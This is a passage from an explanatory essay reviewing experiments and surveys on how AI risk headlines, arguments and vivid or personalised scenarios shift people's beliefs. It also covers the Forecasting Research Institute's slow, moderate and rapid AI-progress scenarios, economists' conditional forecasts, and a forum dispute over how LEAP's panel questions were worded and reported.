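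Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks (threats to humanity as a whole). Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

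The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. With that many tests, some effects will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
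| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 out of 100 readers each raising their rating by one point, so the headlines had a modest effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly in most of the comparisons, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

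The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate risks in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, narrowly missing the conventional 0.05 cut-off for evidence supporting the distraction hypothesis. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the drop. Study 2 was also the only one with British participants, who may have reacted differently. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a weaker and more accurate claim than their title.

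The three ratings measure beliefs about AI rather than worry, although Hoes and Gilardi write about people's concerns. The capability question is also ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, and a person can be sure that AI could cause a catastrophe but think it very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first study that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each. Since the clearest effects are on the capability question, they don't show that readers came to expect a catastrophe.

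The ratings are also an imperfect measure of priorities. Someone rating risks one at a time can give them all a high score, but newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, a claim that experiments on individual readers can't test.

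### Arguments with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested arguments about extinction risk from AI, with and without objections, in a series of polls of about 570 Americans. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again.

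The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The main poll of 500 people left out the counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate in the main poll rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points) from 24%.

The counterarguments may therefore have reversed the effect of the arguments. But AI Impacts compared separate polls, the first of them tiny, rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, and it describes the exercise as small and scrappy. If the effect is real, it matters for AI scenarios, because a continuous story has no natural place for objections. Someone who reads the same story in a newspaper article that quotes a sceptic may come away with a lower estimate than before.

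The polls also show how little some of these probabilities mean. Participants rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People who chose from a set of ranges gave substantially lower starting estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because the ranges included "less than 1%" and made small answers seem more acceptable.

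The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising people's estimates. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards this number. The median starting estimate was 11%, so at least half of the participants began above 5%. If the reader is right, an argument meant to cause concern reassured these participants because its number was lower than their own.

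### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him and raised counterarguments. People who attend a public lecture spend much longer on an argument than people who answer an online poll.

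The average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

Kestin and Soares also report a much larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but the average is a better guide here. Attendees chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so the median can jump 20 points if only a few people near the median move up one range.

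The survey had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the increase the talk caused. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given a higher answer because they thought it was expected of them after the talk. Attendance was voluntary, and the audience was far from typical. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5%. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched sample, and those who left without answering may have been less impressed by the talk. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

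Attendees had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", an assumption the researchers' survey did not include. So an attendee who answered 70% might have given a much lower forecast without that assumption if they expected governments to step in.

Changes also depended on how much people already knew. The 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. The 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups had given similar estimates before the event. The results are consistent with scenarios having the most influence when they describe possibilities people haven't considered, but ten experts are too few to support any conclusion about experts in general.

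Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that attendees had really updated their beliefs. But several of the experiments with forecasters showed that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Victims, statistics and doomsday articles

An experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis tested the effect of vividness by keeping the risk the same and changing how the story presented it. Public talks and headlines can't isolate this effect because they vary in many ways at once. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post by her research team, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a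 single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

All the stories increased concern, and those about a single victim increased it more. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant but only 0.06 (standard error 0.03). If this is in points on the rating scale, it is equivalent to 6 more readers out of 100 raising their rating by one point. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for nearly all of the difference in concern. But the team did not vary vividness separately, so another feature of the victim stories could have produced both the higher vividness ratings and the greater concern.

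The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. An imagined future can therefore be at least as gripping as a real event. But the study measured worry about AI risks, and people may become more worried about nerve agents without thinking an attack is more likely.

The style of a text can also matter less than its content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks". They gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without such language. On nearly every question, the results suggested that the language made no meaningful difference.

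Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. They report the results as *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times more probable if views changed than if they didn't.

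| Question | Result after reading the Doomsday packet |
|---|---|
| Is AI's effect on society positive or negative? | More negative (Bayes factor about 147,000 for a change) |
| Can testing make AI safe? | Less confident (about 37 for a change) |
| Will AI replace human workers? | Little or no change (about 7 against a change) |
| Could humans lose control of AI? | Inconclusive |

The readers' general opinion of AI became much more negative, but their views on losing control of AI, the danger that articles about AI catastrophe most often describe, did not clearly change. The articles may have made people dislike AI without convincing them of a particular future, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a change in this belief.

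These results compare the same 97 people before and after reading, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues also asked different questions before and after about loss of control and safety testing, so part of the drop in confidence in safety testing may only reflect the change in questions. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable, because it came from a single general question and the change was very clear.

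### Which messages people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

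The survey used maximum difference scaling, which measures priorities better than separate ratings do because people have to choose between options. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own experience. The third fits the evidence that people find events less likely when they struggle to imagine them. But the survey didn't test any of them, and its results don't show whether respondents thought extinction was unlikely, found it unpleasant to think about, or thought a petition couldn't affect it.

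Messages about extinction may still have an effect, since a message can rank last out of 18 and persuade more people than no message would. Nobody in the survey had to sign anything, and people aren't always good at predicting what will move them. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, including the Centre for Future Generations, and are arguing for a strategy, though the ranking went against the theme that many people in AI safety care about most.

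The survey also helps explain why studies of individuals have found little support for the distraction hypothesis. When people have to choose, they already put jobs and children well ahead of extinction. A few headlines would have to shift those priorities a lot before people stopped caring about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi similarly found that every group in their third study rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

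### From feeling close to supporting a policy

If people ignore risks they can't relate to their own lives, one remedy is to write each reader into the scenario. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that does this. A participant fills in a form about their life, and the system works out how an event might begin for them and what it would lead to. It then gives them the opening of the scenario to continue writing. Whenever they pause, it suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

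The system uses AI, but the futures in the two experiments were not about AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the As-If Machine group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the other, with 894, the group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to read an expert-written story on the same issue, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored than the other groups, in standard deviations.

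| Outcome | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk feels | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy support | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security: how close the risk feels | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy support | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Personalised writing made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised support for satellite security much more than support for science funding. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 standard deviations means the average person in the As-If Machine group supported satellite security more strongly than about 71% of those who had read a story. For science funding, the figure is about 56%, where 50% would mean no effect.

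One explanation is that people had fewer fixed opinions about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect on that topic because it is less polarising. In the science experiment, the writing increased policy support among people who knew little about science funding and had almost no effect on the rest. But the researchers also measured support differently, using two questions for science funding and seven for satellite security. They chose the seven partly to leave more room for answers to rise. The change in questions may therefore explain part of the difference between the topics.

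The comparison with a story also has a weakness. In the science experiment, the story was about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, while the As-If Machine group wrote about delayed care, so any difference between the groups could come from the subject as well as the personalised format. The satellite experiment is less open to this problem because both groups dealt with a cyberattack.

A similar experiment on climate change found no effect on participants' views on policy. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,654 American parents who each read about two versions of 2050, one with limited climate action and one with strong policies. Some read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of either a person living in 2050 or their own child as an adult, with the child's letters using the child's name and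 other details.

The letters made parents feel more concern for future generations than the report did, but they didn't detectably increase support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity. The estimated effects on policy support were −0.01 for the stranger's letters and −0.05 for the child's, both well within the range of chance. In an exploratory analysis, parents who read the letters thought the good future less likely than those who read the report. A vivid story about a desirable future can apparently make it seem too good to be true, at least when people also read a vivid story about a worse one.

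This result needs some caution because the groups might differ for reasons other than what they read. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had opened both futures, as they had planned in advance. That left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. More people apparently gave up on the letters than on the report, and those who continued may have been unusually interested in climate change.

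Menon and Zhang's experiment also found an increase in concern but not in policy support. They connect this result to other research finding that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it. The satellite experiment, on a less polarising issue, is an exception.

### The experiment nobody here has run

None of these experiments randomly varied whether people saw a labelled base case alongside a vivid alternative about AI. They can show that a text changes people's answers, but not whether a vivid scenario displaces the forecast its authors stand by, because participants were never given such a forecast.

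Powdthavee and colleagues came closest in format, since every parent saw two contrasting futures. But the futures were about the climate, and neither was labelled as the central expectation. The experiment compared letters with reports and had no group that read about only one future.

In *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed people in the United States and Germany and gave a randomly chosen group scientific information about how automation is likely to affect jobs. The information reduced their concerns, although the effect depended on their prior beliefs. Vivid stories tend to increase concern and scientific information can reduce it, but these experiments don't show which has the stronger effect when people read both.

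A suitable experiment would need four groups. One would read nothing, one only a base case, one only a vivid alternative, and one both, with the base case clearly labelled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people gave an AI disaster an average chance of 10% after reading only the base case, 22% after only the vivid alternative, and 14% after both. Compared with the base case alone, the vivid alternative would have added 12 points by itself but only 4 alongside the labelled base case, which would therefore have prevented two-thirds of the increase. Comparing labelled and unlabelled versions would show how much of this effect was due to the label.

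Researchers should also ask readers which future the authors considered most likely. Two readers might both give the disaster a 40% chance for different reasons. One who correctly names the base case disagrees with the authors about the probability, while one who names the disaster has mistaken the alternative for the base case. Better labelling would help only the second reader. Asking again a month later would show whether people forget the label before they forget the story.

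The base case could be a consensus forecast, though researchers would have to decide whose to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median date for AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. A base case that used the experts' date might therefore make people expect faster progress even before they read the vivid alternative.

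## What expert panels do with AI scenarios

Researchers running an experiment with a labelled base case can get the base-case forecast from a panel of experts. They ask the experts for the probability of each of several scenarios, a forecast conditional on each scenario, and an unconditional forecast. Because the same experts give all three, anyone can check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

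The Forecasting Research Institute has used the same three AI scenarios in two projects. The first, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked economists and four other groups how AI would change the American economy. The second, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers monthly over three years. LEAP's question about the scenarios led to a public dispute in late 2025.

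### Three levels of AI progress

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030.

| Field | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves existing technologies | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
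| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels, with the film adaptation and the contracts |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

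A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than one, but nobody has to be using it. For example, if driverless taxis could go anywhere but every city banned them, the world could still match the moderate scenario.

No measurement can show which of these descriptions fits the world best. Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents to imagine a panel of experts voting on the question at the end of 2030, and asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. A vote gives the question a definite answer, but respondents have to predict both AI progress and the experts' opinions. The method may also favour the moderate scenario, because experts might choose it as a compromise if, for example, AI becomes brilliant at software while robots remain clumsy.

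Before answering, respondents also read LEAP's preliminary averages from June 2025, which were 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. These numbers may have influenced their answers.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. After removing those who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, so respondents thought about the scenarios for much longer than participants in most of the experiments described so far.

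The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, describes the 69 as "leading economists". Only two of them came from the group of Nobel laureates and other prominent economists that Karger and colleagues invited. Most of the others study growth, technology or AI, and 37% have published in one of the top five economics journals. Compared with everyone invited, the economists who took part were less experienced and more often European. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of experienced and North American economists.

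### How likely the panels think each scenario is

The table shows the average probability that each group gave to each scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups' averages are close, but individuals within each group disagree widely. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance, but the average is higher because some economists gave it much more.

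The number of options may also have affected these figures, because people tend towards equal shares when they divide probability among the items on a list. With three scenarios, that would pull an answer for rapid progress up towards 33%. Everyone in the study saw the same three scenarios, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

Respondents then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They gave an unconditional forecast for each outcome, plus one forecast for each scenario. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2050:

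| Outcome | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

Growth is the yearly average over the preceding five years, and incomes are in 2023 dollars. *Labour force participation* is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when people retire or give up looking, but not when they lose a job and look for another.

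The economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined probability of 61%, yet their unconditional growth forecast is barely above the recent rate. In their written explanations, they often argued that businesses take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Electricity, for example, took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecast for the years to 2030 is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

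In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can run a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Even then, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050, slower than the average from 1951 to 1973. In their extreme scenario, Anthropic's economists had growth reaching 15% a year by 2030. Forecasters can thus accept similar descriptions of AI and still reach very different conclusions about the economy.

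Some of the caution may come from the survey itself. Respondents entered their forecasts on a screen that prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept the forecasts too close to the past.

The medians also leave out the economists' uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of a lower figure and a 10% chance of a higher one. For labour force participation, the range was 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

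### Weighting the scenarios

Weighting the economists' conditional forecasts for participation in 2050 by the scenario probabilities gives

0.386 × 59.2% + 0.474 × 57.0% + 0.140 × 55.0% = 57.6%.

Their actual unconditional forecast was 58.3%, or 0.7 percentage points higher. Each economist may still have been consistent, because the weighting rule applies to one person's averages, while the published forecasts are medians across many people. Such a gap can arise, for example, among three hypothetical forecasters who are all consistent and give slow and rapid progress a 50% chance each.

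| Forecaster | Participation if slow | Participation if rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62% | 54% | 58% |
| Ben | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Carla | 58% | 50% | 54% |
| Median | 60% | 54% | 58% |

Weighting the two conditional medians equally gives 57%, but the median unconditional forecast is 58%. The median for slow progress is Ben's forecast and the other two are Ana's, so nobody in the group holds the combination of views that the bottom row seems to describe.

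The average of a single person's conditional medians, weighted by probability, may not match their unconditional median either. Suppose someone expects participation of about 59% unless progress is rapid, gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and expects participation of 30% if it happens. The weighted average is 0.86 × 59% + 0.14 × 30%, or about 55%. But 86% of this person's probability lies near 59%, so the median stays close to that figure and would hardly change if the rapid scenario were twice as bad. A median unconditional forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an unlikely scenario could do, and readers who care about that also need the conditional forecast.

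Real inconsistency was common too. A person's unconditional forecast should fall within the range of their three conditional forecasts, because one of the three scenarios must turn out to be the best match. Karger and colleagues asked the experts to reconsider any answers that broke this rule, then excluded those that still did. For participation in 2050, they excluded 9 of the 69 economists. They also excluded 143 of the 401 members of the public, who had not had a chance to revise their answers. People who read a set of scenarios, even with a probability for each, probably can't be relied on to combine them into a forecast.

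The weights that Karger and colleagues gave to different economists also affect the forecasts. Before weighting, the median economist expected participation of 60% in 2050 overall and 58% with rapid progress. Weighting lowered these figures to 58.3% and 55%. The correction is reasonable, but it widened the gap between the two forecasts from 2 to 3.3 percentage points. The economists' estimates of how rapid progress would affect work are therefore less precise than the published figures suggest.

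### What the forecasters disagree about

Economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. If he is right, a panel that agreed on which scenario was coming would also largely agree about the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the forecasts. *Variance* measures how spread out a set of values is, using squared distances from the average. It splits into two parts:

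total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages.

For the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, 94.9% of the variance was within scenarios and 5.1% was between them. These shares include both each economist's own uncertainty and disagreement among economists, so Karger and colleagues split them again.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
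| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement among experts makes up 16.4% of the total variance. Almost all of it is about how AI would affect growth in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percentage points come from disagreement about which scenario will happen. The pattern is similar for participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios rises to 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about which scenario will happen is 0.2%.

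A rough calculation shows why differences between scenarios account for so little of the variance in growth. Rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds about one percentage point to growth, so the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12. That is roughly 5% of the total variance, which is about 2.2. An unlikely scenario adds little to the variance unless its effects are enormous, but it can still matter for planning.

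One weakness of the method is that it combines slow and moderate progress into one category, because Karger and colleagues had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. The economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, and the calculation counts any effect of that disagreement as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is probably modest, however. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60%, at the expense of moderate progress, would lower expected growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

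The other weakness is that two people can read the same scenario and picture different things. One might imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress, and another might imagine something far more capable. The calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

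A simpler comparison supports their conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median growth forecast of 2.6% for 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest. The differences were much larger when Karger and colleagues split the economists by how much growth they expected under rapid progress. Those who expected at least 5% a year by 2030 had a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 58% for the others.

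A vivid scenario about AI's abilities therefore leaves most of the economic question open. A persuasive account of superhuman AI in 2030 may make readers think it more likely, but economists who had already accepted that premise still disagreed about whether growth would be ordinary or extraordinary.

### Which figures readers see first

The Forecasting Research Institute opens its summary with the economists' unconditional forecast that AI will improve a lot by 2030 but the main economic indicators will stay close to their historical trends. It then reports that the economists give rapid progress a 14% chance, and describes the effects it would have.

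The summary's treatment of policy is less careful. It highlights the economists' estimate that a retraining programme would raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, or 2.76 million people, in the rapid scenario. The paper's unconditional estimate is half as large. Economists said whether they supported each policy without assuming any scenario, so the unconditional estimate is the better match for the 71.8% who supported retraining.

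In the abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Karger and colleagues also begin with the unconditional forecasts. They then report that participation would fall to 55% by 2050 with rapid progress, and that AI would be responsible for about half of the decline, "equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs". They make clear that this forecast is conditional, but don't mention that economists gave the condition only a 14% chance.

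Karger and colleagues got the 10 million by subtracting the rapid forecast of 55.0% from the slow forecast of 59.2% and treating the 4.2-point difference as the effect of AI. In a population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is about 11 million people, which they rounded down. Applying the same method to the unconditional forecast of 58.3%, which is 0.9 points below the slow forecast, gives about 2.4 million people.

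A journalist who wrote that economists expect AI to eliminate 10 million jobs would overstate their forecast by a factor of about four, because that figure comes from a scenario with a 14% chance. Printing a scenario's probability next to its most striking number in the abstract could make this mistake less likely. "Lost jobs" is also imprecise, because the calculation counts people who leave the labour force, some of whom may have chosen to stop working.

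### The dispute over LEAP's question

LEAP described the same three scenarios to its panelists but asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the institute announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

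In November 2025, a critic on the same forum published *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. The post at first objected only to the choice of scenarios. Over the following weeks, the critic added objections to how the institute had reported the results. One of the LEAP report's authors replied in the comments, speaking personally rather than for the institute.

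#### Too few options

The critic argued that even the slow scenario described enormous progress, close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). No scenario described AI stagnating or improving only modestly. The critic worried that this would make panelists treat a large advance as the minimum and give higher estimates.

The author replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so those who expected stagnation could choose slow progress. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and other questions in LEAP covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people had even complained that the slow scenario had already happened.

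The author is right that every possible future has a best match among the three. But we can learn little from the result about how many panelists expect stagnation, because those panelists are counted together with the ones who expect exactly what the slow scenario describes. The reply also doesn't rule out the bias that worried the critic. The author trusted the panel to be sophisticated enough to understand the question, but the Stanford doctors were experts too, and their probabilities still depended on which diagnoses were listed.

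The institute could measure the effect by giving half the panel a fourth scenario, stagnation, in which AI hardly improves. Suppose slow progress got 28% on the three-scenario list, while stagnation and slow progress together got 45% on the four-scenario list. The shorter list would then have made the panel look considerably more confident about AI progress.

The slow scenario is more demanding in some fields than in others. The critic exaggerated how demanding it is overall, since it includes AI that rarely solves hard problems and robots that need help with a dishwasher. Its software requirement no longer looks high, given METR's estimate that the best models of February 2026 could do 12-hour tasks, although test tasks are usually tidier than freelance jobs. The critic has a stronger case on robotics, having pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a robot that could do various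 household chores until mid-2032. The comparison is rough, because the slow scenario only requires robots to handle coffee and dishwashers.

The lack of a lower option may matter more for the public. In the institute's timelines survey, the public's median date for AI reliably doing eight-hour software jobs was 2037. Doing these jobs reliably is a higher standard than doing half of them, but someone who expects it in 2037 might well want an option below "slow".

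#### Vote shares reported as probabilities

On 20 November, the critic added that a predicted vote share is not a probability. If an election forecast gives a candidate 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. Two invented panelists show how this applies to LEAP:

- Dev is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress, 60% moderate and 10% rapid.
- Elif is certain that the panel will be unanimous. She sees a 30% chance that everyone will choose slow progress, a 60% chance of moderate and a 10% chance of rapid.

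Dev and Elif can both answer 30% for slow progress, even though Dev thinks there is no chance that it will be the most common choice and Elif thinks there is a 30% chance. LEAP's question couldn't distinguish between these views, so the critic was right that the institute couldn't read the answers as probabilities of the scenarios.

The author defended the question as a form of *intersubjective resolution*, in which researchers score predictions against what other people will say because no direct measurement exists. This is a good reason to ask about the panel's votes, and it lets researchers reward accurate answers, but it doesn't justify leaving the votes out when reporting the results. The author accepted part of this criticism and promised to make clear that the figures referred to the best-matching scenario.

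A vote share corresponds to one kind of probability. A panelist who expects an average of 30% of members to choose slow progress should also think there is a 30% chance that a member picked at random will choose it. But this is less interesting than the probability of slow progress itself, and few readers would guess that the institute meant it.

LEAP's wording also didn't specify whether panelists should give the most likely share of experts or the average share across possible outcomes. In the critic's example, LEAP asks what share of volcano experts in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted, and a panelist thinks an eruption has a 51% chance. The critic assumed that the panelist should answer 100%, because the experts will nearly all agree and an eruption is slightly more likely than not. That is correct if the question asks for the most likely share, but if it asks for the average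 share, the panelist should answer 51%. If some panelists gave the most likely share and others the average one, the average of all their answers would be hard to interpret.

By 2 December, the institute had reworded both its report and its forum announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The critic thanked the institute for the change and credited another forum user, titotal, with helping to persuade it.

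Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Dev would answer 0% for slow progress and Elif 30%. The dispute can't have prompted this wording, because the survey started in October, before the dispute began. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute shortened the result to the probability that a scenario would "most closely match the world in 2030". This again leaves out the imagined panel, but the error is much smaller because the number is a probability.

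#### How much wording can matter

The critic also cited a 2023 survey in which the institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

The author objected that this difficulty is specific to very small probabilities, which seems right. People rarely think about numbers as small as 1 in 15 million, so examples can help them a great deal. Most people can grasp 23% either as a percentage or as roughly 1 in 4, so the format should matter much less.

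The critic's other example is closer to LEAP's case. In a survey by AI Impacts, the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question referred to "tasks" or "occupations". The author replied that the two words may describe different achievements, so experts could reasonably give different dates. The achievements probably do differ, but perhaps not by enough to explain a 69-year gap. The critic was right that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from a single version of it. The author said that LEAP includes experiments on wording and that the institute would publish more of the results.

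### A second reading in February 2026

LEAP gave its members a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Its panelists thought slow progress was less likely than the original respondents had. The experts and superforecasters also thought rapid progress was more likely. The table shows the median probabilities.

| Group | Slow, original survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, original survey | Rapid, LEAP |
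|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
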